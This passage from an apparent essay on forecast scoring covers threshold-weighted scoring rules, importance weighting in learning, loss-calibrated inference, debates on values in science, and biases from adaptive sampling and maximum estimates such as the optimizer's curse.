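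The same reversal appeared in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A simple model predicted each quarter from the previous few, using a fixed relationship and a fixed amount of noise. A more flexible version let both change over time. When forecasting the current quarter, the flexible model had a better (lower) CRPS on growth (0.292 against 0.330) and on inflation (0.143 against 0.167). When the researchers kept only about the most extreme tenth of quarters, those with very low growth or very high inflation, the simple model scored better, narrowly on growth (0.654 against 0.659) and more clearly on inflation (0.214 against 0.236). On the same high-inflation quarters, all four models in the study seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which is hard to believe.

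### Weighting questions instead of answers

Gneiting and Ranjan proposed a score that concentrates on extremes without encouraging exaggeration. Let F(z) be the forecaster's probability that the outcome will be at or below z. The CRPS is the sum, or strictly the integral, of the Brier scores for all these probabilities, and the threshold-weighted version gives each of them a weight:

∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

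where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The weight depends on the threshold z and not on the outcome y. Someone worried about floods can put a weight of 1 on every level above four metres and 0 on every level below. The forecaster then has to say each night how likely the water is to pass four metres, five metres and so on, and the employer scores every answer, including those for nights when the river hardly rises.

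This score stays proper for the same reason that scores with fixed weights do. An honest report gives the lowest expected Brier score at each threshold, and a weight set in advance cannot change that, so it also gives the lowest expected total. Exaggerating the chance of high water no longer improves a forecaster's score, because any probability given to high water is penalised on quiet nights. In the simulation, the extremist ranks last again. On the US data, the flexible model again scores better for the current quarter, by 0.052 to 0.062 on growth and by 0.018 to 0.026 on inflation.

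The score can also be computed by moving every value below the threshold up to it. Allen, Bhend and colleagues explain in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate probabilistic forecasts* that any probability the forecaster placed below four metres counts as probability of exactly four metres, and an outcome of two metres counts as four. Applying the ordinary CRPS to these altered values gives the same result. The score therefore doesn't depend on how she divides her probability among harmless levels, but it still depends on how much she puts on dangerous ones.

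Holzmann and Klar found a way to keep a weight that depends on the outcome. They distort the forecast themselves before scoring it, so the forecaster has no reason to. If the weight is 1 above four metres and 0 below, they keep only her forecast of how high the water will get if it passes four metres, and score it only when the water does. Allen and colleagues point out that this tests her predictions of how severe a flood would be, but not of whether one will come. Two forecasters who put the chance of a flood at 1% and 99% would get the same score if they agreed on how high the water would be in a flood. Holzmann and Klar therefore suggest adding a separate score, such as the Brier score, for whether the event happens.

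Even when extremes are scored honestly, the better forecaster may still be hard to identify. Lerch and colleagues found that threshold-weighted scores often made this harder, because they ignore much of the data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares how probable each forecast made all the observations. The ordinary logarithmic score comes close to doing this. If no observation passes the threshold, the weighted score favours whichever forecast gave extremes the lowest probability. In one simulation with 100 observations, the data came from a distribution with frequent extremes. As the threshold rose, tests with weighted scores more often picked the forecast that underestimated those extremes.

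The weighted scores have done better in other settings. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) includes a simulation with several variables in which most of the weighted scores distinguished between two forecasts that the unweighted scores could not. Whether weighting helps seems to depend on where the forecasts differ and how many extremes the data contain.

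The dilemma still affects comparisons of weather models. Some recent studies compared AI models with physics-based ones only when an extreme event occurred. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, objected that this favours models that predict extremes more often. They converted each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities and scored them with the threshold-weighted CRPS, using global forecasts for 2020 and about 20 million forecast-outcome pairs for each variable and forecast range. Two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, ahead of the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The ranking hardly changed as the researchers raised the threshold, even to record-breaking levels. But they used the same outcomes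 to convert the forecasts and to score them, so the results measure how much information the forecasts contain, not how well anyone could have used them at the time.

### When importance depends on something else

So far, the weight on a prediction has either been fixed or depended on that prediction's outcome. It could also depend on some other fact. Levinstein gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who almost lost his second bid for the US Senate. Because he won and later became president, Robert Caro's multi-volume biography of him is worth reading. If he had lost, accurate beliefs about his boyhood would have mattered much less.

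This is a problem for epistemic utility theorists, who judge credences by their accuracy and try to derive rules of rationality from that, such as the rule that credences should obey the laws of probability. The derivations need a proper measure of accuracy. Theorists can use fixed weights to count physics for more than the colour of someone's socks, but Levinstein argues that they cannot let the importance of a belief depend on what else is true.

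A traffic forecast shows why. Suppose there is a 25% chance that officials will order an evacuation tonight. The bridge will jam with a probability of 80% if they do and 20% if they don't, so the overall probability of a jam is 35%. The planners check the forecast only if there was an evacuation. The forecaster's expected penalty is then

0.25[0.8(1 − x)² + 0.2x²],

and her best report is 80%. In general, if a credence in X counts only when Y is true, it drifts from the probability of X to the probability of X given Y. As an answer to the question "Will the bridge jam if there is an evacuation?", 80% is perfectly accurate. But a bus company that wants to know whether to run tonight's service would take it for the overall chance of a jam.

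A less extreme weighting distorts the report less. If the planners count each error nine times after an evacuation and once otherwise, the best report is 65%. The earlier formula still applies, with w1 now the average weight when the bridge jams and w0 the average weight when it doesn't. If jams were equally likely with and without an evacuation, these averages would be equal and the report would not be distorted. A weight that depends on other facts therefore distorts the report only when those facts are evidence about what is being predicted.

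Levinstein proved that no score can allow such weights and also have all four of the properties that epistemic utility theorists usually want. The score should be additive, meaning that the total is a sum of separate penalties for each credence, and truth-directed, meaning that moving credences closer to the truth always improves it. It should also be differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly with the credence, and proper whatever the forecaster's credences are, including when the weight is evidence about the prediction.

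The proof considers the penalty for a single credence x in a claim X. Let s(x,1) be the unweighted penalty if X is true and s(x,0) the penalty if X is false. The expected penalty is

A·s(x,1) + B·s(x,0),

where A is found by multiplying the probability of each situation in which X is true by its weight and adding the results, and B is the same sum for the situations in which X is false. At the best report, the slope of this expression is zero:

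A·s′(x,1) + B·s′(x,0) = 0.

Moving a little probability between two situations in which X is true but the weights differ leaves the probability of X unchanged, so a proper score must have the same best report as before. But the move changes A but not B, so the old report no longer satisfies the equation. In the bridge example, moving five percentage points from "jam without evacuation" to "jam with evacuation" leaves the chance of a jam at 35%, but with weights of nine and one, the best report rises from 65% to 69%.

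Levinstein considers two ways to avoid this problem. One is to deny that importance varies in this way, which he finds implausible. The other is to give up additivity, so that the value of one credence depends on other credences. He thinks this would be a big departure for the theory and poorly motivated, since a correct belief about where Johnson was born seems to matter more in a world where he became president, whatever else the believer thinks.

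Janda (2023), in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, replied in *Philosophical Studies* that all four properties are compatible with varying weights if the underlying score is itself improper, with a distortion that cancels the one caused by the weights. In the flood case, the weights of nine and one move the best report from 0.1 to 0.5. Janda's score therefore treats a report of 0.1 as if it were 0.5 and stretches the rest of the scale to fit, so that 0.05 counts as 0.25, 0.55 counts as 0.75, and 0 and 1 stay where they are. The forecaster still does best when scored as if she had reported 0.5, but she now gets that score by honestly reporting 0.1. With equal weights, the stretched score would be improper, since she would do best by reporting 0.02.

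The reply accepts that Levinstein's theorem is correct, but it requires the scorer to know in advance the probability that the forecaster is supposed to report. If her credence is 0.3, the score built for 0.1 will lead her to report 0.63. Janda admits that this is a demanding assumption and does not know a way around it. Philosophers can take the probability to be the agent's own credence, but then each agent needs a different score, and a new one whenever her credence changes. Stretching the scale differently would not avoid the problem, because moving probability between two situations in which X is true would still shift the best report, unless the penalty changed with x in exactly the same way in both. So no additive and differentiable score that is fixed in advance for every forecaster can be proper and let the importance of X vary.

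For practical purposes, a designer can give fixed extra weight to combined claims, much as threshold-weighted scores do with water levels. The planners can heavily weight two predictions, "there will be an evacuation and the bridge will jam" and "there will be an evacuation and the bridge will not jam", and score both every night. The honest reports are 20% and 5%, so the planners can work out that a jam has an 80% chance if they evacuate. The forecaster's credence in a jam tonight, which the bus company needs, stays at 35%. This would not satisfy Levinstein, who wants the value of holding that 35% credence to depend on whether there is an evacuation, but it gives the planners the accuracy they care about without misleading anyone else.

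## Where do the errors fall when a learner cannot get everything right?

When a learner cannot represent the true pattern, its goals help determine which of its beliefs will be wrong. Weighting predictions by importance is harmless if the learner can hold any credence, but it makes a more limited learner more accurate on the predictions that count most and less accurate on the others.

Suppose a learner forecasts rain but can store only one number. Half of all days have an east wind and a 20% chance of rain, and the other half have a west wind and a 60% chance. If the learner minimises its average Brier score, it will store 0.4. If errors on west-wind days count three times as much, it will store (0.2 + 3 × 0.6)/4 = 0.5. The table shows the squared gap between the stored number and the true chance of rain.

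| What the learner stores | East-wind days | West-wind days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (equal weights) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 (west wind counts three times) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 (any weights) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one number, the weights improve the west-wind forecasts but make the others, and the average, worse. The weights have no effect when there are two numbers, because improving one forecast no longer worsens the other.

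The 0.5 is the overall chance of rain in a town where the wind blows from the west on three days out of four. A learner that trained in the first town and then moved to this one would do better with the weights than without them.

### What weights do to a misspecified model

Statisticians call such a move covariate shift. Some situations become more common and others rarer, but what tends to happen in each situation stays the same. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) introduced the standard correction, which weights each training example by how common its situation is in the new setting, divided by how common it was in the training data. In the example, the weights are 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for west-wind days and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for east-wind days, which is the same three-to-one ratio.

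Whether the correction is needed depends on the model class. Let D(x) be the expected loss of accuracy, on the logarithmic score, from using a model's probabilities in situation x instead of the true ones. With plenty of data, weighted fitting finds the model that minimises

Σ w(x)p(x)D(x),

where p(x) is how common the situation is in the training data and w(x) is its weight. D(x) is never negative, and it is zero only when the model is exactly right about x. If the class contains the true pattern, that pattern makes every term zero, so it is the best model under any positive weights. If the class does not contain it, some terms have to stay above zero, and the weights influence which ones.

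In a well-specified class, the weights only add noise. Suppose the wind made no difference to the rain, so that one number was enough. Counting half the days three times as heavily would then raise the variance of the learner's estimate by a quarter, as if it had seen 80 days instead of 100. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) shows more generally that, for a large set of well-specified problems, no method can beat ordinary unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor, even though unweighted fitting uses no data from the new setting. In certain worst cases of misspecification, no method can beat weighted fitting. A designer who doesn't know whether the class contains the truth therefore has to choose between weighting, which makes the estimate noisier, and not weighting, which can put errors in the wrong places.

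### Weights in large neural networks

A large neural network can often fit every example in its training data, so it is not obvious that it has to trade one error against another. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what importance weights do in this case. They trained networks on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, counting errors on one animal up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the networks answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, Byrd and Lipton found no clear relation between the weights and the answers. On a typical test picture, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. (The first figure is slightly flattering, because each of the 17 answers was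 a majority vote over nine runs.)

A simplified case shows why the effect fades. Put every cat at −1 on a line and every dog at +1, and let the network choose a boundary b between them and a steepness s, which controls how quickly its confidence grows with distance from the boundary. For confident answers, the logarithmic penalty on a picture at distance d on the correct side is close to e^(−sd). If errors on dogs count w times as much, the total penalty is

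w·e^(−s(1 − b)) + e^(−s(1 + b)),

which is smallest at b = −ln(w)/(2s). With w at 256 and s at 5, the boundary sits at −0.55, more than halfway to the cats. But as long as every picture is on the correct side, the network can always lower its penalty by becoming more confident, so training keeps raising s. By the time s reaches 50, the boundary is at −0.055, and it ends up midway between the two animals. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out a formal theory of this process.

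A penalty on large parameters stops s from growing, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect. They were uneasy about this remedy because the effect's strength then depends on the penalty as well as the weights, and nobody had a principled way to choose the penalty. Dropout, another common safeguard against overfitting, did not restore the effect.

A network can ignore the weights without having learned the truth. The rain forecaster with two numbers ignores the weights because it has found the right probabilities. Byrd and Lipton's networks ignored them because they had no training errors left to trade off against each other, yet they still misclassified 15–20% of the test pictures. When the researchers mislabelled 5% of the training pictures, the networks fitted the wrong labels too, and the weights still made little difference. Where the remaining test errors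 fell seemed to depend on which examples the networks had seen. Removing some of the pictures of one animal made the networks favour the other, and giving extra weight to the remaining pictures of the first animal did not correct this.

Developers often stop training long before the weights lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually trained it on such tasks for three or four passes through the data, but with the more extreme weights its answers took over 100 passes to settle.

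*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines what happens early in training. A small network was trained on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. Without loss re-weighting, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but could not distinguish the two rare ones until step 183. With re-weighting, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

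The theory explains the order of learning. In a simplified network, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data, which grows with the square root of the number of examples. If common digits have ten times as many examples as rare ones, the network learns to tell the common ones apart about 3.2 (√10) times sooner. Weighting each digit by one over the square root of its frequency cancels this advantage exactly. Because the simplified network can fit every label, it reaches the same final result with or without the weights, which change only the order of learning.

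The older result still matters for larger models. Example weights still affect what a network learns when developers retrain only its last layer, the case that *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses, because the few parameters being trained cannot fit every example. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that very flexible models can also be misspecified, although most of the theory about them assumes that they are not.

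### Fitting beliefs to one decision

Some designers deliberately change where a learner's errors fall. A learner that follows Bayes' rule combines its earlier credences with new data to get a posterior, which is its credences about everything it is uncertain of. The exact posterior lets it make the best decision for any utilities, so it can form its beliefs before considering its goals. But computing the exact posterior usually takes too much computation, so the learner has to use a simpler distribution instead. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) concludes that keeping the two steps separate is then no longer optimal.

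Suppose the exact posterior for tonight's water level has two humps, with a 90% chance that the level will be close to 2 metres and a 10% chance that it will be close to 5, and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres around each. The dike holds up to 4 metres, and officials should evacuate the area if the chance of a flood is above 5%. The learner can store only a single bell curve. One standard method fits the curve to the larger hump, which gives a flood probability of practically zero. Another matches the mean and variance of the whole posterior, which gives 3.7%. With either method the officials would not evacuate, even though the chance of a flood under the exact posterior is about 10%.

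A wider curve, centred on 2.3 metres with a standard deviation of 1.33, gives the correct 10%. It also gives a 16% chance that the water will be below 1 metre, which the exact posterior practically rules out. That error does not harm the officials, but it would mislead a bargeman who needs a metre of water to leave the harbour.

Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani introduced this approach, called loss-calibrated inference, in 2011. It seeks an approximation that leads to good decisions, evaluated under the exact posterior, even if another approximation would be closer to that posterior overall. A learner that could store the exact posterior would not need an approximation.

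The methods that designers use in practice can be less innocent. Let p be the exact posterior, q the approximation and u(h, θ) the utility, always positive, of decision h in state θ. The usual variational version chooses q to maximise

E_q[ln u(h, θ)] − KL(q, p),

where the first term is the average log utility under q, and the second measures how far q is from p. This total can never exceed the logarithm of the true expected utility of h, so raising it seems sensible. But if q is free to take any shape, the total is highest when q is proportional to p × u. The previous section found the same distortion in a forecaster whose score depends on the outcome.

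Suppose officials believe there is a 50% chance of a flood. Staying is worth 10 if there is no flood and 1 if there is, and leaving is worth 6 either way, so leaving has the higher expected value, 6 against 5.5. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (2021) describes an algorithm that alternates between fitting q and choosing the best decision under q. If such a procedure starts from the decision to stay, it will lower the chance of a flood to 1/11, or 9%. Staying then looks better, so the procedure stops there, having adjusted the belief to suit the decision. The designer can catch this mistake by running the procedure from each decision and comparing the final totals (ln 6 for leaving and ln 5.5 for staying), but 9% would still be the wrong chance of a flood to report to anyone else.

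The distortion need not be this large. In an illustration in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, the calibrated approximation describes the posterior almost as well as the standard one does. That work extended the method from choices between a few options to decisions on a continuous scale, such as how high to build a wall. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) adapted it to another family of approximations by adding a factor that represents the decision problem. Post-hoc calibration seems the best of these for keeping beliefs apart from goals, since a designer who adjusts an approximation afterwards can keep the original for other users. (Integrated training, which a later section covers, applies a similar idea to ordinary predictors.)

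### Choosing which distinctions to draw

A rain forecaster that can store only two probabilities has to choose which two kinds of day to distinguish. If it separates weekdays from weekends, it will store a 0.4 chance of rain twice. Both numbers are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help someone who can already judge the chance of rain from the wind.

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, asks whether such choices are already part of what an agent values. One way to choose distinctions is to calculate the value of a representation:

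value = expected utility of the best plan made with it − cost of using it.

On this view, the goal comes first and the distinctions follow from it. A robot that trims the hedges of a maze has to represent their height, while one that only has to find the exit can manage with a floor plan. Someone who saw only the two representations could guess which robot had which job. (A later section looks at reinforcement learners whose models keep only what matters for reward.)

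Aronowitz argues that people do not fit this picture. She imagines Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?", and this affects what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly holds her old values. On the more usual view, Masha's values have changed but she still divides up the options in the old way.

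The argument relies on evidence that people's distinctions don't come only from their current goals. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event seemed to begin. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. This result supports the claim that habit and culture shape distinctions, but it doesn't show that the distinctions are values. Aronowitz also says she knows of no study testing whether past values survive in this way.

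In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza cares about birds and is buying windows. He compares single with double glazing and chooses double, because single-glazed windows are on average slightly worse for birds. He knows that a visible coating matters much more, but he doesn't use that distinction when he plans. On the usual view, Hamza should change how he divides up the windows. Aronowitz thinks that if he keeps dividing them by glazing, he is ambivalent about birds and could reasonably resolve the conflict by caring less about them. That seems to give too much weight to a habit he may have picked up from a shop's catalogue. She is more convincing when she says that distinctions affect action independently of a person's stated goals, and that a person with limited time can't keep revising those distinctions. She does not apply the argument to ideal agents, who could consider every distinction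 at once.

Some argue more broadly that values must enter any learner's assumptions, because data never determine which general conclusion to draw. In *Values in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2025) thinks this argument is too hasty. He gives the example of someone who sees that a sample of a salt has a certain crystal form and concludes that all samples do. She goes beyond her data by assuming that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form, but she makes this assumption because she believes it. If nothing can ultimately justify such assumptions, values can't do so either. Sterkenburg accepts that designers of real learning algorithms also have practical reasons for their assumptions, such as ease of computation.

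### Can scientists report probabilities without values?

Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1950s. Richard Rudner claimed in 1953 that scientists have to make ethical judgements in their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose wrongly accepting that a medical procedure for children is safe would be 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. A scientist who wants to minimise expected harm should accept the hypothesis only if its probability is above 99%. For a batch of shampoo bottles, where the two mistakes might be equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

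Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956, mainly arguing that it is not a scientist's job to accept or reject hypotheses. Philosophers usually also credit him with the view that scientists can assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do, as the Dutch flood forecasters do. Sterkenburg notes that Jeffrey proposed this quite tentatively.

Rudner anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has to decide that this figure is reliable enough, and so accepts a hypothesis about the probability. An ideal forecaster can avoid this problem. If she splits her confidence equally between a 10% and a 30% chance of rain, her credence in rain is 20%, and she doesn't need to accept any further hypothesis. But scientists who spend years calculating a probability do have to decide when the result is good enough to publish.

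*Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* (Parker 2014) reconstructs a different objection, based on climate science, that Eric Winsberg developed partly with Justin Biddle. Climate scientists run many computer models and calculate probabilities from the spread of the results. That spread depends on how earlier scientists built the models, including which physical processes they added first and how they simplified them. The evidence often did not determine these choices, and Winsberg argues that in those cases social values influenced the choices. For instance, modellers worked hardest on surface temperature and droughts because people care about them more than about pressure high in the atmosphere.

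A defender of Jeffrey can answer that scientists should correct for such influences, just as a doctor who knows a test gives many false positives allows for this when she reads the result. Winsberg thinks climate scientists can't do the same, because different people made thousands of interacting choices in building their models over several decades. One simplification may even compensate for another, so that making one process more realistic makes the whole model worse.

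Parker and Winsberg later put the argument in terms of probability in *Values and evidence* (2017). A scientist wants to know how probable a hypothesis is given the new evidence and everything she already knows. She can't calculate that, so she replaces part of her knowledge with a model that distorts it. Parker and Winsberg point out that if the modellers had had other priorities, the model would have had different distortions, and the same knowledge and evidence would have produced a different probability. Comparing several models may not reveal the problem, since their builders may have had similar priorities.

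Parker and Winsberg distinguish setting priorities from wishful thinking. If a German weather agency gives priority to rainfall in Germany, that doesn't raise or lower its forecast of rain in Hamburg. The agency has chosen where to be careful, without favouring any answer. But the choice can harm people. African countries that rely on European and North American models may get worse rainfall forecasts, and so be less prepared for floods and droughts. Jebeile and Crucifix (2021) call this risk "epistemic inequality". Choosing which distinctions a model makes can have similar effects. If an ecosystem model treats several species as one, a community that depends on one of them can't use the model to find out how a new policy would affect its food supply.

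One of Parker's two reservations about how far Winsberg's original argument goes is that practical convenience can also settle choices that the evidence leaves open. A team may add a process to its model because it already has the code, because its members are experts on it, or because a leading group has done the same. Winsberg would need to show that social values decided particular cases, but he concedes that the reasons for most of these choices are now hidden. Parker's point is a good reply to the claim that social values are everywhere, but it does less to separate beliefs from practical goals in general, because saving effort is a practical goal too.

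She also argues that scientists don't know enough to justify precise probabilities, and that rougher estimates are less sensitive to modelling choices. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "likely" for anything from 66% to 100%. Different modelling choices might change a calculated probability from 78% to 83%, but the finding would still be "likely". In its 2007 report, the panel judged it likely that warming would fall between 40% below and 60% above the average of the models. For an average of 3°C, that means 1.8°C to 4.8°C. This range was often wider than the ranges to which individual studies gave a 90% probability.

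Parker does not claim that either point refutes Winsberg, and a small change can still move a finding from one category to another. Rough estimates also leave more for the people acting on them to work out. On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" covers probabilities from 0 to 33%. Officials who should evacuate once the probability reaches 24% could not tell from that word whether to evacuate.

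## Does saving data or computation distort beliefs?

A learner that stops collecting data once it has enough for its purposes can form biased beliefs, even if it records every result correctly. The bias appears when the decision to stop depends on the results and the learner then averages them as if it had fixed their number in advance. Stopping a calculation early can cause the same problem. A learner can avoid the bias by accounting for its own choices, but that takes memory and computation, which it was trying to save.

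### Giving up after a bad result

Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so that it is worth 0 on average. A learner tries it once, gives up if it loses, and tries once more if it wins. Half of all such learners record an average of −1. The others finish with an average of +1 or 0, with equal chance, so their mean is 0.5. Over all learners, the mean is

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25.

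The payoffs are not skewed overall. Among 100 learners, about 50 lose a point on the first try and stop. The other 50 win a point and try again, and their second tries add up to roughly zero, so the 150 payoffs average about 0. But each learner sees only her own results, and a first loss makes up her whole record, while a first win makes up only half of it.

A diner who has a bad first meal at a good restaurant doesn't go back, so she never finds out that the cook was ill. If her first meal at a mediocre restaurant is unusually good, she goes back and learns that it is mediocre. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named this pattern the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. People and organisations often seem averse to risk and change, and Denrell and March suggested that this may come from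 having stopped trying things that first went badly, rather than from a fixed trait.

A learner who samples less after bad results, without stopping entirely, can also end up with beliefs that are too low. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who takes two samples of a payoff that averages zero, then ten more if the first two averaged above zero but only one more if they averaged below. If the payoffs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the learner's final estimate averages −0.14, and 59% of such learners end up below zero. This happens because ten new samples dilute a first average of +1 to about 1/6, while one new sample dilutes a first average of −1 only to about −2/3. The bias grows with the noise, reaching −0.71 with a standard deviation of 5, and fades as samples accumulate. It reverses if the learner takes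 more samples after bad results than after good ones.

Researchers have used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. It also affects online reviews, because poor early reviews put off buyers who could correct them.

### Correcting the averages

Clinical trials and online experiments often assign more patients or customers to whichever option looks best so far. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that if an option's results affect how many times the learner picks it, the average recorded for that option is too low in expectation. They assumed that better results never make the learner less likely to pick an option, and that when the learner passes over an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it picks. Several standard algorithms meet both conditions.

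Suppose two treatments each cure half of all patients. Doctors give each treatment to one patient, then give a third patient whichever did better, with ties going to the first treatment. The recorded cure rate of each treatment will be 43.75% on average. The company running the trial may only want to find the better treatment, but a scientist who uses its data to estimate how well each one works will, on average, underestimate both.

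One correction is to take two samples at every step, using one to decide what to try next and the other only for the estimate. Another is to divide each result by the probability that the learner would have picked that option, so that results from rarely chosen options count for more. Nie and colleagues proposed a third, based on maximum likelihood. It picks the true averages that would make the results most probable, given that the learner made exactly the choices it did. If the learner dropped an option after two bad results, the method takes into account that two good results would have kept that option in the trial.

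The table shows how the corrections performed for a learner that picked at random one time in ten and otherwise picked the option with the best average so far. The ranges cover four settings, with two or five options and 8 to 40 samples.

| Method | Share of the bias remaining | Mean squared error, compared with plain averages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averages | 100% | 100% |
| Separate samples for estimating | none in expectation | 123–135% |
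| Dividing by the probability of the choice | none in expectation | 244–399% |
| Conditional maximum likelihood | 2–9% | 52–94% |

Removing the bias can make the estimates less accurate overall, because they become noisier. The likelihood method did better on both bias and overall accuracy, but the analyst has to know the learner's rule for choosing, and Nie and colleagues had to add random noise to the choices to make the calculation work. Neither that method nor separate sampling can correct the bias in data already collected in the ordinary way.

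### What a Bayesian can expect

A learner that uses Bayes' rule to update on everything it has seen avoids the bias on average, whatever its stopping rule. Suppose an option wins either 75% or 25% of the time, and the learner gives each possibility a credence of 50%. It stops if the first try loses and tries once more if the first try wins.

| What she sees | How often | Her credence that the option is good |
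|---|---|---|
| Loss | 50% | 25% |
| Win, then loss | 18.75% | 50% |
| Win, then win | 31.25% | 90% |

The final credences, weighted by how often they occur, average exactly 50%, which is where she started. This has to be so because if she expected her credence to average 60% tomorrow, she would already have reason to hold 60% today. No stopping rule can change this average, because her expected future credence equals her present one at every point where she might stop.

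She does not even have to consider the rule when she updates. The probability of her results and of her stopping there, if a hypothesis is true, is

P(results | hypothesis) × P(stopping | results).

The second factor is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when she compares them.

Half of these Bayesians still end up below 50%, and fewer than a third end up above it. Denrell proved that this pattern holds generally when payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions and a higher belief leads to a larger sample. Most learners then end up below the average they started from, though a minority with very favourable beliefs balance them out. Someone who surveyed these learners might conclude that they were prejudiced against the option, although all of them had reasoned correctly.

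The guarantee also covers only what the learner can expect given her prior. In one of Denrell's examples, the prior is centred on 0 and the noise in a single observation has the same variance as the prior, so her estimate is half of what she observes. If the option is actually worth 5, her estimate will average 2.5, an error that only someone who knows the true value could predict.

The guarantee fails if she forgets how she got her data. Suppose a friend follows the same stopping rule and tells her only how his last try went. If she treats it as an ordinary try, she will lower her credence to 25% after a loss and raise it to 75% after a win. But his rule makes the last try a loss 69% of the time, so her credence will fall to 41% on average. If she takes the rule into account, her credence should be 32% after a loss and 90% after a win, and it will again average 50%.

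*The distorting effects of deciding to stop sampling information* (2021) reports that when people sample to choose between two options, the average of a sample can become correlated with its size. Learners who ignore sample size can then misjudge the process that produced the numbers. People seem to make this mistake. In the paper's experiments, they drew different conclusions about the same process depending on why they had sampled it.

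Stopping an analysis because one likes the answer is a different error. Suppose a scientist uses a simulation to estimate an effect that is really zero, and the simulation is equally likely to return +1 or −1. If she gets +1, she likes the answer and accepts it. If she gets −1, she runs the simulation again and averages the two answers. Her final estimate will be +0.25 on average, a bias equal and opposite to that of the learner who gives up after a loss. If she discards the −1 instead of averaging it with the second answer, her final estimate will be +0.5 on average.

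Wanting a particular answer does much less damage if the learner is a Bayesian. Suppose she gives a false claim a 50% probability and keeps collecting data until she is 95% sure of it. To reach 95%, she needs data that are 19 times as likely under the claim as under its negation, and the chance of ever getting them is at most 1 in 19, however long she continues. By contrast, someone who runs an ordinary significance test after every observation, and stops at the first positive result, will eventually find almost any effect she wants. The Bayesian's protection depends on counting every observation, including unwelcome ones.

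### Picking the best estimate

In the three-patient trial, each treatment's recorded cure rate averaged 43.75%, below the true 50%. But the higher of the two recorded rates averaged 68.75%. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, an effect that James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose two options are both worthless, and a learner's estimate of each is +1 or −1 with equal chance. At least one estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the expected maximum is

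0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5.

If the learner uses these estimates only to choose an option, and evaluates that option with a new, independent estimate, the new estimate has an expected value of 0, which is correct.

Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, introduced this double estimator to fix a problem in Q-learning. Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning method that values an action by adding the reward it brings to the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Because the learner finds that best action by taking the maximum of its estimates, every lucky error raises the values of the actions that lead to it. With a discount factor of 0.95, an error of e that enters at every step can build up to

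e(1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 20e.

Van Hasselt used roulette to show that Q-learning can overestimate the value of actions. The learner could make any of 170 bets, almost all of which lose about 5 cents per dollar on average, or stop playing for a reward of $0. After 100,000 rounds in which Q-learning updated its estimate of every action, it valued each bet at more than $22. With learning steps that shrank more slowly, it still valued them at about $9.60. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, each learned from separate experiences. When it updates one set, it uses that set to pick the best next action and the other to estimate that action's value. Its estimates approached the true values much faster.

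Double estimation can undervalue the best option when the options differ. Suppose one option is worth 0 and the other 0.5, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1. The maximum of the estimates averages 0.875, which is too high. The double estimator averages 0.375, which is too low for the best option, because the learner picks the worse one a quarter of the time. But 0.375 is what the learner's own imperfect choices will earn on average.

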